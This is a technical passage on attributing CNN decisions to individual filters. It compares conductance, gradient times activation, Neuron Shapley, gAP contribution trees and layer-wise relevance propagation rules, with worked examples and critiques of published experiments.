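In the saturation example, the network computes $y = 2x$ and then $z = \min(y, 1)$. The baseline is $x = 0$ and the input is $x = 1$, so $y = 2$ and $z = 1$. A slight change in $y$ has no effect on $z$. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times activation, although $z$ depends entirely on $y$. Conductance follows $y$ from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 until $y$ reaches 1 and 0 afterwards, which gives a conductance of 1. (The paper has $\max(y, 1)$, which does not saturate at this input.)

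To see how gradient times activation can overshoot, let $y = x$ and $z = \max(y - 1, 0)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.1. The output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the output. Conductance is 0.1 because it counts only the rise from 1 to 1.1, where the ReLU is on. The paper uses an input slightly below 1, where the ReLU is off and gradient times activation correctly gives 0. If biases are counted as in the previous section, the bias contributes the missing −1.

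| | Saturation | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 1.1 |
| Internal influence, averaged along the path | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 |
| Drop in output when $y$ is set to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Internal influence can also have the wrong sign. If a neuron falls from 0 to −1 and the network passes its value on unchanged, the output falls by 1, yet the influence is +1. A ReLU neuron cannot go below zero, but its activation can be lower on the photograph than on the black baseline image. If it falls from 3 on the baseline to 1 on the photograph and the gradient is always 1, its conductance is −2, while gradient times activation is +1. The two scores differ here because conductance measures the neuron's change from its baseline activation, while gradient times activation measures its change from zero.

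### Agreement with ablation

In tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues, conductance predicted the effect of ablation less well than gradient times activation did, although the examples above suggest it should do better. The table shows the correlations for GoogLeNet on 100 images and for a sentiment classifier on 100 sentences. The last four columns come from a different test, feature selection, in which conductance did best.

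| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentences | Accuracy with 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

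For the images, each score's correlation covers the ten filters which that score ranked highest, so the four correlations describe different sets of filters. The correlation for internal influence is negative because the numbers that encode the words in the sentence network are mostly negative, and internal influence leaves out the factor that would take their sign into account.

Single-filter ablation favors gradient times activation because ablating one filter is close to taking a gradient. Conductance also includes gradients from much darker versions of the image, where most other filters respond less or not at all. Two small examples show the effect. Suppose two filters each have an activation of 1.

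| Target | Effect of removing one filter | Gradient × activation | Conductance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a + b)$: either filter is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\max(0, a + b - 1)$: both filters are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient times activation exactly predicts the effect of ablating a single filter in both cases, while conductance does so in neither. But in the first case, a list based on single-filter ablation would leave out both filters, even though removing them together would reduce the target to zero. A high correlation with single-filter ablation therefore doesn't show that a score handles redundant filters well.

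Dhamdhere and colleagues ran a somewhat different test, removing GoogLeNet's filters cumulatively in order of conductance until the predicted class changed. This took 3.7 filters on average, out of 5,484. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only five images. They did not report this test for gradient times activation, so the results don't show which of the two leading scores is better.

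In a small digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues selected the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, set them all to their baseline values at once, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline activation. Computing the scores took 564 seconds for conductance, even with only ten steps, and 14 seconds for the simpler product. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline by fixed rules, had an error of 145.7 and took 15 seconds. The researchers warn against expecting conductance and the simpler product to perform equally well elsewhere, since the simpler product can still fail under saturation.

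The feature-selection test checks whether the top filters identify a class. For each of four groups of five ImageNet classes, Dhamdhere and colleagues scored the filters on about 30 images per class and kept those with the highest total score for any class. They then trained a linear classifier on these filters alone and tested it on about 20 other images per class. Conductance had the highest average accuracy for every number of filters tested, and its lead was largest with five. Internal influence did slightly better with 15 filters in one group, which contained five kinds of water vessel (72.0% against 70.7%).

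I would give this test less weight for tracing, because a filter can help a new classifier tell the classes apart without having affected the original network's decision. The published version of the paper keeps the feature-selection results in its main text but leaves out the ablation study.

*Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* has the ablation results closest to an actual trace, because most of its targets are filter responses. Cheng and colleagues removed each channel of a VGG-16 layer in turn and correlated the drop in the target with each of four possible scores. The columns run from the class score down to the first stage, one stage at a time.

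| Score | Class score → stage 5 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the contribution map (gAP) | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| Maximum of the contribution map | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Mean gradient | 0.623 | 0.421 | 0.497 | 0.545 | 0.472 |
| Maximum gradient | 0.454 | 0.456 | 0.567 | 0.594 | 0.606 |

These figures are for ImageNet, and those for PASCAL VOC are similar. Computing gAP's scores takes about 50 milliseconds per image, compared with about 10 seconds for the ablations. The correlations support gAP's choice of score, but they probably overstate the accuracy of the lower part of the ranking. Cheng and colleagues found that a few channels in each layer account for most of the contribution, and a handful of large values can produce a high correlation even if the small ones are in the wrong order.

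### What replaces the filter

An ablation result depends on what one puts in the filter's place. If the new value is $r$, the gradient predicts a drop of

$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,(A_{ij} - r)$$

With $r = 0$, this is gradient times activation. Shrikumar and colleagues set $r$ to the activation on the baseline image, which is the natural counterpart to conductance. Cheng and colleagues set it to the channel's average activation, although gAP's formula compares the channel with zero.

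The difference can be large. In the worked example from the previous section, filter 1 had activations (2, 0, 1, 3) and gradients (1, −1, 0, 2), and contributed 8. Replacing all four activations with their average, 1.5, lowers the sum before the ReLU by only 5, because the filter still contributes 3. If a filter has the same activation at every position in every image, setting it to zero removes its whole contribution, while setting it to its average changes nothing.

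Replacing a filter's output with zero measures what that output added compared with no output at all. But if the filter is almost never inactive, zeroing it gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, which may cause some of the damage. Replacing the output with its average avoids part of this problem and measures only what was unusual about the filter's response. Tests that delete or add pixels require the same choice. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual practice of replacing deleted pixels with zero but starting from a blurred image when adding pixels back, and they mention random values as a third option. A reported correlation with ablation results means little unless the replacement value is also given.

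### Neuron Shapley

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with redundancy by removing filters in many combinations. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat the $n$ filters of a network as players in a team. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance, for instance its accuracy, when only the filters in the set $S$ work normally and every other filter outputs its average. The value of filter $i$ is

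$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all filters. Each term is the improvement from adding filter $i$ to a set of others, and the weights give every set size equal importance. This is the only formula that divides up the whole performance, gives nothing to a filter that never makes a difference, treats interchangeable filters alike, and adds up correctly when one adds two performance measures.

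Inception-v3, the image classifier in their main experiment, has 17,216 filters, so the number of sets is astronomical. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put all the filters in a random order and remove them one by one, recording how much the performance drops each time.
2. Stop once the performance is close to zero, and count the remaining filters' drops as zero.
3. Repeat with new orders and average each filter's drops. Keep sampling only those filters that could still fall on either side of the cutoff for the top 100.

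The third step borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem of how to divide a limited number of trials among uncertain options. On a smaller network, this step cut the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 each to under 10,000. Stopping early reduced the number by roughly another factor of ten.

Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, where they detect things like color and vertical stripes. Later filters for all kinds of objects may depend on them, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that 20 filters do most of the classifying.

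Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with one based on conductance, which took about twice as many removals to bring accuracy down to chance. For the class "carousel", removing the top ten filters lowered accuracy to 20% when they were ranked by Shapley value and to 64% when they were ranked by conductance. The test suits the Shapley value because it estimates how removals affect accuracy, whereas conductance explains the score for a particular image. Still, the gap is large, and according to the researchers the two methods require about the same amount of computation.

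Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which integrated gradients and the Shapley value reasonably disagree. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ goes from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input half, because changing either one alone leaves the function at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

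Ranking filters by score may not produce the best short list, even if each filter's score is perfect. Suppose filter A alone is worth 2, while B and C are worth nothing alone but 5 together. The best single filter is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes. Møller and colleagues prove that one ranking of input features works for every size if the best set of each size contains the best set one size smaller. Filters that work only in combination can violate this condition.

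### Evidence from pruning

Engineers also rank filters to decide which ones to prune, since removing the least important filters makes a network smaller and faster. Molchanov and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion to estimate how much the training loss would change without a given filter. For a filter set to zero, the first-order term is gradient times activation, with the loss as the target and the sign reversed. Their criterion is therefore closely related to gAP's score.

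In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) compared the Taylor criterion with the gradient, the size of the filter's weights, and relevance, which layer-wise relevance propagation computes by passing the class score backwards according to fixed rules. They removed 55% of the filters from ResNet-50 and VGG-16, retraining as they went, and tested the networks on a collection of scene photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.4% with relevance, 80.3% with the Taylor criterion, 80.2% with weight size and 78.7% with the gradient. VGG-16's results after pruning were much closer, ranging from 84.0% with relevance to 82.1% with weight size. However, the VGG-16 network pruned by relevance needed about 50% more computation than the one pruned by the Taylor criterion.

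Pruning results are indirect evidence for a trace because pruning tests the bottom of the ranking, while a trace uses the top. Retraining also lets the remaining filters compensate for the removed ones. Good pruning results don't imply that a ranking is the right one, either. In small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, Yeom and colleagues found that relevance and weight size preserved the decision boundary about equally well, but the first 250 neurons that each criterion removed overlapped by at most 10%, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

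Hatefi and colleagues returned to the idea in *Pruning by Explaining Revisited* (2024), which optimizes the attribution method itself for pruning and includes transformers. *C-SWAP* (2025) also uses explainability to decide which structures to remove.

### Positions, signs, images and layers

Whichever score one picks, the ranking also depends on several smaller choices, including how to combine the positions of a contribution map. The choice between the sum and the mean matters only when comparing filters from different layers, because maps in the same layer have the same number of positions. In VGG-16, a map in conv1-2 has 256 times as many positions as one in conv5-3. The maximum favors a filter with one strong position over a filter with many moderate ones. On ImageNet, the mean agreed better with ablation than the maximum did in every step that Cheng and colleagues tested. On PASCAL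 VOC, the mean agreed better in every step but the last, in which the maximum was slightly ahead (0.897 against 0.893). The mean's general advantage is expected, since ablation removes the filter at every position.

The ranking also depends on how signs are handled. Ranking by the signed sum puts filters that raised the target at the top and those that lowered it at the bottom, so a list of the top three leaves out the latter. Ranking by absolute value includes both, but the result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after summing over positions. A filter that contributes +9 at one position and −8 at another scores 1 if one sums first and 17 otherwise. The first figure predicts the effect of removing the filter, and the second measures the total size of its contributions, regardless of sign. A safe option is to list the strongest positive and negative filters separately.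 Leino and colleagues selected units this way when they built small single-class classifiers from VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Their chainsaw classifier found 71% of chainsaws with units chosen by influence, compared with 21% with units chosen by activation and 14% for the full network.

Ranking filters for one image shows which ones mattered for that image, while averaging their scores over a class shows which ones the network usually relies on. If a filter helps on half the images and hurts on the other half, its contributions can cancel in the average. In the same fully connected layer, Leino and colleagues found that removing units in order of their class average lowered the output almost as fast as using a separate order for each image. Earlier layers may well behave differently, because their filters respond to details that vary more between images.

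Averaging over too few images can also make the ranking unstable. Yeom and colleagues repeatedly drew ten examples per class for their small networks and compared the 250 neurons ranked most important each time. With the Taylor criterion, two lists shared only about half of their neurons. With the gradient they shared 64% to 76%, and with relevance about 93%. Under the Taylor criterion, the lists of least important neurons were much more stable, overlapping by 83% to 92%. Anyone averaging gradient times activation over a class should therefore repeat the ranking on a second sample before naming the top filters.

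Comparing filters from different layers is harder. Conductances add up to the same total in every layer that carries the whole signal, so a filter's share of that total has a clear meaning, but the average share is smaller in layers with more filters. A share of 1% is below average among the 64 filters of conv1-2 and five times the average among the 512 filters of conv5-3. Gradient times activation scores don't add up to the same total in every layer, because the bias remainder changes from layer to layer. Yeom and colleagues rescaled the gradient-based scores within each layer before comparing them, which assumes that every layer matters equally.

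Shares also cannot be added across layers. If one early filter drives one late filter and the target depends on nothing else, each filter's conductance equals the whole change in the target. The Shapley value, computed over both layers at once, gives each filter half. For a trace, the full amount in each layer is more useful because the early filter's contribution passes through the late one.

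## Repeating the split down to the first layers

One gAP step explains a response in terms of the filters one layer or stage below it. Cheng and colleagues repeat this step to trace a class score down to the first stage of VGG-16. They split the score among the filters of conv5-3, then split the responses of the most important of those filters, and so on. The result is a contribution tree, with the class score at the top and filters for edges and blobs at the bottom.

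### Building the tree

The tree uses only the last convolutional layer of each stage: conv5-3, conv4-3, conv3-3, conv2-2 and conv1-2. Given an image and a number $N$ of filters to keep at each split, the procedure is:

1. Take the class score before softmax as the target, and conv5-3 as the layer to split it over.
2. Backpropagate from the target to that layer and multiply gradients by activations, which gives one contribution map per filter.
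3. Rank the filters by the mean of their maps and keep the top $N$.
4. Find the peak position in each of these filters' maps. The filter's activation there becomes a new target.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new target, one stage lower each time, and stop after conv1-2.

Every repetition starts a fresh backward pass from a single neuron, which keeps the routes through different conv5-3 filters apart.

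The new targets are always above zero, so their own ReLUs never block the gradient. A filter with a positive mean contribution must have a positive contribution in at least one position, which requires a positive activation there.

For a photograph of a person, the top three filters in conv5-3 were 389, 277 and 259. One branch ran from filter 277 to 255 in conv4-3, 216 in conv3-3 and 127 in conv2-2. Cheng and colleagues describe the tree as a person splitting into a face and a hand, and the face into an eye, a nose and a lower jaw. They got these names by looking at a picture of what drove each peak. The procedure gives only filter numbers, positions and contributions.

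### The size of the full tree

Without selection, every target would have one branch for each filter in the layer below. The number of ways to choose one filter in each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers is

$$512^3\times 512^3\times 256^3\times 128^2\times 64^2 = 2^{104} \approx 2.0\times 10^{31}$$

The 2022 preprint of *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* gives $2.5\times 10^{22}$ for this product, which is too small by a factor of about 800 million. Either number is too many pictures for anyone to compute or look at.

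Using one layer per stage cuts the number of possible paths to $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion, so most of the remaining reduction has to come from selecting filters. With three filters per split, the tree has at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 entries below the class score.

| Filters kept per split | Entries, five layers | Backward passes, five layers | Entries, all 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
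| 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 363 | 121 | 2.4 million |
| 5 | 3,905 | 781 | 1.5 billion |
| 16 | 1,118,480 | 69,905 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |

At about 50 milliseconds per pass, the tree with three filters per split takes six seconds and the one with 16 takes nearly an hour. The smaller tree's 363 pictures are still a lot to study, so Cheng and colleagues also built an interactive version in which the user chooses what to split next. A user who opens one filter at each level sees 15 filters after five passes.

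A full tree of 363 entries has to list some filters several times, because its lowest level has 243 entries and conv1-2 has only 64 filters. The repeats may refer to different places in the image, since each has its own peak position.

### Uneven contributions and overlapping filters

A few filters supply most of the contribution, so it is reasonable to keep only those. When Cheng and colleagues sorted each layer's filters by contribution, the remaining filters formed a long tail. Sorting all the filters by the effect of ablation gave nearly the same curve.

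The number of filters with positive scores also varies with depth. Nearly all the filters in conv1-2 had positive scores when the target was a response in conv2-2, but far fewer than all 512 filters in conv5-3 did when the target was the class score. Keeping a fixed number $N$ of filters may therefore capture much of the positive contribution to one target and little of it for another. One alternative is to keep enough filters to reach, say, 80% of the positive contributions, though this makes the size of the tree hard to predict.

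In the later layers, many filters support a target at nearly the same positions, so a list of the top three could show the same ear three times. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues turn each contribution map into a mask of its strong positions. They measure the overlap of two masks as the number of positions in both divided by the number in at least one. Going down the ranking, they drop any filter whose mask overlaps a higher-ranked one by more than 0.9. This threshold is strict, since two masks of 20 positions each must share at least 19 to exceed it, and sharing 18 gives an overlap of only 0.82. Overlaps above 0.9 were common in the high layers and rare in the low ones.

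They call this merging, but the algorithm they use, non-maximum suppression, removes the lower-ranked filter instead of combining the two. To keep the totals right, the removed filter's contribution has to be added to that of the filter that stays. Filters that contribute at the same place may also detect different things. One may respond to the texture of fur and another to the outline of the ear it covers, and their masks could easily coincide on the 14 × 14 grid of conv5-3.

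Overlapping filters are also a problem for the ablation tests. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that several filters often produce a response together, which makes removing them one at a time a flawed test. They suggest using the overlaps to find such groups and studying each group as a whole, but leave this to future work.

### What the shortcuts discard

Continuing from only the peak position probably loses the most information. One activation in conv5-3 depends on a block of 14 × 14 positions in each conv4-3 feature map. Max-pooling passes the gradient to one position in four, so up to 49 positions of a single filter can contribute, but the tree follows only one. That may be adequate for a filter that detects eyes, but a filter for water or fencing can contribute a little at dozens of positions, with no single position typical of the rest.

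Melander and colleagues have some evidence for the shortcut. In ResNet-50, contributions occupied fewer positions than activations did. This held for both gradient times activation and integrated gradients, and whether the target was the top class score or a measure of the network's uncertainty. But the contributions may still be spread over many positions. Melander and colleagues also sum over all positions to get a channel's net effect, and a single peak can't replace that sum.

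To keep all the positions, one can take the filter's whole contribution $\sum_{ij} G_{ij}A_{ij}$ as the next target instead of the peak activation, holding the gradients $G_{ij}$ fixed. This still takes only one backward pass per filter, but the picture for the next level no longer corresponds to one place in the image.

The shortcut also makes percentages lower in the tree easy to misread. Suppose a filter in conv5-3 supplies 30% of the class score, its peak position supplies 40% of that, and a filter in conv4-3 supplies 25% of the activation at the peak. The conv4-3 filter then accounts for 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3% of the class score along this branch. A tree that labels it "25%" correctly gives its share of the peak activation in the filter above, but that percentage can't be compared with those on other branches until each is converted to a share of the class score.

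Each split drops small contributions, and the losses compound. If the top three filters supplied 60% of each target, the lowest level of the tree would account for $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of the class score after five splits, even with no loss from the peaks. When Cheng and colleagues tested whether the selected filters are enough to classify images, they came close to the original network's accuracy with 16 filters per split, many more than the three shown in their pictures.

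The tree omits negative contributions because step 3 keeps only the top of the ranking. This excludes filters that directly lower the class score, as well as some that raise it indirectly. Suppose a conv5-3 filter lowers the dog score, and a conv4-3 filter keeps it from firing strongly. The conv4-3 filter helps the dog score, but both links in its chain are negative, so the tree includes neither link. Also keeping the three most negative filters at each split, and following each from its lowest position, would recover such cases but increase the tree from 363 entries to 9,330.

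Eight of the 13 convolutional layers are missing from the tree. A link from conv4-3 to conv5-3 does not show which filters in conv5-1 and conv5-2 carried the signal. The first split also skips the fifth pooling layer and two fully connected layers, which lie between conv5-3 and the class scores.

### The dog with a cat's ear

Cheng and colleagues used the tree to diagnose why a VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog as a cat with a probability of 99%. When they split the cat score, filter 328 of conv5-3 had the largest contribution, 32.3%, though the paper doesn't say what total this is a percentage of. When they then split filter 328's peak response, filter 330 of conv4-3 had the largest contribution, and its contribution map was strongest at the dog's ear.

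The image patches that activate filter 330 most strongly were cats' ears, and the dog's ear had a similar shape. With the dog's ear covered, the network classified the picture correctly, with a probability of 65% for dog.

That is a large change. Assuming the probabilities come from a softmax, the cat score was at least 4.6 higher than the dog score before the ear was hidden, and at least 0.6 lower afterwards. The trace also showed the ear's resemblance to a cat's, which a heatmap could not have shown even if it had highlighted the ear.

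The experiment supports the claim about the ear better than the claim about the filters, because covering the ear removed the input to every filter that responds to that part of the image, not just 328 and 330. A direct test would be to set filter 330 to zero and measure how far filter 328's response falls, then do the same with filter 328 and the cat score. Covering an equally large patch elsewhere on the head would also help, because hiding any part of an animal's face can change the prediction. Since the mistake was to prefer one class to another, the cat score minus the dog score might have been a better target than the cat score alone, because the contributions of filters that respond to any furry animal would mostly cancel out.

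### From picket fence to church

An adversarial image is one altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In another example, VGG-16 recognized a picket fence with a probability of 92%, but after such an alteration it classified the picture as a church with a probability of 100%. Cheng and colleagues split both decisions among the filters of conv5-3 and compared the highest activation of each important filter in the two images.

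| Important for | Filter | Change in highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Picket fence | 181 | −11.3 |
| Picket fence | 146 | −14.5 |
| Picket fence | 100 | −4.7 |
| Picket fence | 499 | −11.1 |
| Church | 33 | +8.7 |
| Church | 440 | +10.4 |
| Church | 188 | +16.4 |
| Church | 466 | +5.5 |

The attack thus weakened the evidence for the fence and created evidence for a church. The averages over the whole ImageNet validation set show the same pattern for the four most important filters of each category.

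Some of this pattern comes from how the filters were chosen. A filter that ranks near the top for "church" on the altered image is likely to be unusually active on that image, so it will tend to be less active on the original. The same applies in reverse to the fence filters. Choosing each class's filters from other photographs would remove this bias. The effect would probably remain, because the changes are so large, but it might well be smaller.

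The comparison also stops at conv5-3, so it does not show how a barely visible change to the pixels grew into a change of 16 in a late filter. One could look for the stage where the two trees diverge by building both down to conv1-2 and comparing them level by level.

### The sea behind the boat

A tree can also show that a filter for an object depends on the object's surroundings. In a photograph of a boat, filter 331 of conv5-3 responded strongly at the boat. Splitting its peak response gave filters 169, 404 and 115 of conv4-3 as the top three contributors. Filter 169 was the most important, and its contribution map lay on the sea. A heatmap of conv5-3 would have highlighted the boat without showing this dependence on the sea.

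To find out how common such cases are, Cheng and colleagues used PASCAL-Context, which adds background labels to PASCAL VOC photographs. They traced each class down to conv4-3, turned the contribution maps into masks, and gave each mask the label of the background region it overlapped most. They listed the most frequent labels for each class and concluded that context is critical for recognizing objects.

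That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Water fills much of a typical photograph of a boat, so even randomly placed masks would often get the label "water", and one would need to know how often. The example explains only why filter 331 responded. To find out whether the boat score depended on the sea, one would have to ablate filter 169 and measure the score.

### Class specificity by layer

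By building trees for many images, one can count which classes use which filters. Let $N_c$ be the number of times a filter ranks in the top three of a split in trees for images of class $c$. Cheng and colleagues define the filter's discriminative degree as

$$D = \frac{\max_c N_c}{\sum_c N_c}$$

It equals 1 if the filter appears for only one class. If the filter appears equally often for all $C$ classes, the value is $1/C$, which is 0.05 for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC.

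Values were small for filters in low layers and much larger for those in high layers. This fits the usual view that all classes share the early detectors for edges and colors. The upper levels of a tree therefore distinguish one class from another, while the lowest levels may look much alike for a dog and a church.

In the high layers, $D$ was largest for ResNet-50, then VGG-16, then AlexNet, an older and shallower network. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks have more discriminative filters, which would help explain their higher accuracy. But the number of filters could produce the same order. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if every class had a fixed top three filters in the last layer, there would be 3,000 places. On average, each filter would be in the top three for about 1.5 classes in ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels in that layer, 6 in VGG-16, which has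 512, and 12 in AlexNet, which has 256. $D$ would be higher in the wider networks for that reason alone.

*ConceptFlow* (2025) found a similar progression by a different method. It assigns human-readable concepts to filters and computes how these concepts change between each pair of filters in adjacent layers. For the class "seal", low-level concepts such as "black" and "furry" lead to body parts such as "tail" and "claw", and eventually to "is seal". Some of the later concepts, such as "fast", aren't visible in a still photograph, so the network may have learned only that they go with certain animals.

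### Other ways to trace through the layers

Layer-by-layer tracing is older than gAP and doesn't require gradients. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, start from the predicted class and work back to the pixels using only the weights and the activations:

- In a fully connected layer, they keep every neuron whose activation times its weight is positive.
- In a convolutional layer, they multiply weights by activations for each neuron they are following, add up the products for each channel below, and continue with the channel that has the largest sum.
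- At a max-pooling layer, they continue with the largest of the pooled values.
- Where a shortcut connection in a ResNet joins the main branch, they follow whichever of the two contributed more.

Between neighbouring convolutional layers, these are the same products that gAP obtains by backpropagation, but Mopuri and colleagues select from them very differently. They start with many neurons in the fully connected layers, then follow one channel per neuron through every convolutional layer. If one channel adds 3.0 to a response and another adds 2.9, they drop the second. Starting from many neurons partly makes up for this, because the chains end at many different pixels, and the method discards pixels that have too few others nearby.

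The output is a set of points in the image, called fixations. To test the method, a box was drawn around the points and compared with the object's true position. An image counted as an error if the class was wrong or the boxes overlapped by less than half. On VGG-16, the error rate was 55.2%, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 56.5%. On ResNet-101, it was 54.3%, worse than CAM's 48.3%.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the chains pass through the right filters. Mopuri and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the position in the next layer: moving to the strongest position in the chosen channel, and staying at the same position. The results hardly differed, so they used the second, which is faster. Evidently, a test of location can give nearly the same result for different routes through the network.

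Their adversarial examples support the same conclusion. In two pictures altered to fool VGG-16, the fixations still landed on the object although the predicted class had changed. Mopuri and colleagues present this as robustness. This robustness helps in finding objects but is a drawback for explaining the mistake, because the evidence stayed in the same place while its interpretation changed. In the fence example, the difference appeared in the list of filters.

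One can also connect the layers for a whole class instead of a single image. *Summit* (2019) computes how much each channel influences each channel of the next layer, using the part of the convolution that comes from the earlier channel, and aggregates the results over all images of a class. A filter that would appear many times in a contribution tree appears once in the resulting graph, with connections to all the filters it feeds. The graph describes what is typical of the class, so it could easily miss a detail specific to one image, such as a dog's unusual ear.

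*Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow* (2024), or NAFlow, returns to single images and traces how the network's evidence changes from layer to layer. It works backwards from the decision, leaving out the neurons that pooling and ReLUs discarded in the forward pass, and produces a heatmap for every layer. Each heatmap is a weighted sum of all the channels in its layer, with negative totals set to zero. A sequence of these heatmaps can show the evidence narrowing from the whole scene to, say, an ear, but it can't show which filter in one layer fed which filter in the next, because the sum mixes the channels.

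## Keeping branches separate with relevance propagation

A gAP tree keeps its branches separate by starting a new backward pass from a single neuron at every split. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn. An ordinary LRP pass mixes the branches, as an ordinary gradient does. Later work separates them by blocking all but a few chosen filters during the backward pass. This method also expresses every link in the trace as a part of the class score.

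### Conservation and the basic rule

LRP calls the quantity it divides relevance. At the output, the relevance is the class score. The method then splits the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among the neurons below it, in proportion to what each added to that neuron's input. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, write the basic rule as

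$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

where $a_i$ is a lower neuron's activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight connecting it to neuron $j$. The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1 for each upper neuron, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. This property is called conservation. It resembles completeness, except that the total is the score itself and not its change from a baseline.

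In a ReLU network, the basic rule can give exactly the same numbers as gradient times activation. To see why, write $G_j$ for the gradient of the score $y$ with respect to $a_j$, and suppose that $R_j = a_jG_j$ in the upper layer. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1 and the relevance is $y$. If $z_j$ includes the neuron's bias, then $a_j = z_j$ for every active neuron, and the two cancel:

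$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_jG_j = a_i\sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}G_j = a_iG_i$$

Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. The same step then works for the next layer down if max-pooling sends relevance only to its largest input, as it does with the gradient.

In a network with biases, relevance propagation can't both conserve relevance exactly and agree exactly with the gradient. Including the bias in $z_j$ gives gradient times activation, but some relevance goes to the bias, so the layer totals differ. Leaving it out keeps the totals equal but changes the contributions. The general formula of Achtibat and colleagues omits the bias, but their example of a single ReLU neuron includes it in the denominator.

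Neither choice predicts the effect of ablation better in every case. If a filter contributes 6 to a neuron whose bias is −4, removing the filter lowers the response from 2 to 0. The conserving version, which leaves out the bias, correctly gives the filter a relevance of 2, whereas gradient times activation gives 6. But if the filter contributes 1 and the bias is 3, removing the filter lowers the response from 4 to 3. Gradient times activation correctly gives 1, whereas the conserving version gives 4, because it also credits the filter with the 3 that the bias would produce without it.

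### The epsilon and gamma rules

Leaving out the bias can also make the basic rule unstable. Suppose two filters contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron with a bias of 3.9. The response is 4, but the contributions add up to only 0.1, so the filters receive relevances of 200 and −196. The epsilon rule reduces this problem by adding a small constant to the denominator, and the gamma rule by giving extra weight to positive connections:

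$$\text{epsilon:}\quad R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{i'} a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j \qquad\qquad \text{gamma:}\quad R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma\max(0,w_{ij}))}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma\max(0,w_{i'j}))}\,R_j$$

If the sum in the epsilon rule is negative, programs usually subtract the constant instead of adding it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the relevances of 200 and −196 shrink to about 18.2 and −17.8. Their total falls from 4 to 0.36 because the epsilon rule does not conserve relevance. The gamma rule conserves relevance and, as $\gamma$ grows, approaches the z⁺ rule, which divides the relevance among positive contributions only.

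The choice of rule makes a large difference even in the small example used earlier to explain gAP, where two filters contributed 8 and −3, the bias was −1, and the response was 4.

| Rule | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias included in $z_j$ | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Basic, bias left out | 6.4 | −2.4 | 4 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 5.33 | −2 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.92 | −0.92 | 4 |
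| z⁺ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Drop in the response when the filter is set to zero | 4 | −3 | |

The z⁺ rule predicts the effect of removing filter 1 but misses filter 2 altogether, while the basic rule with the bias included does the reverse.

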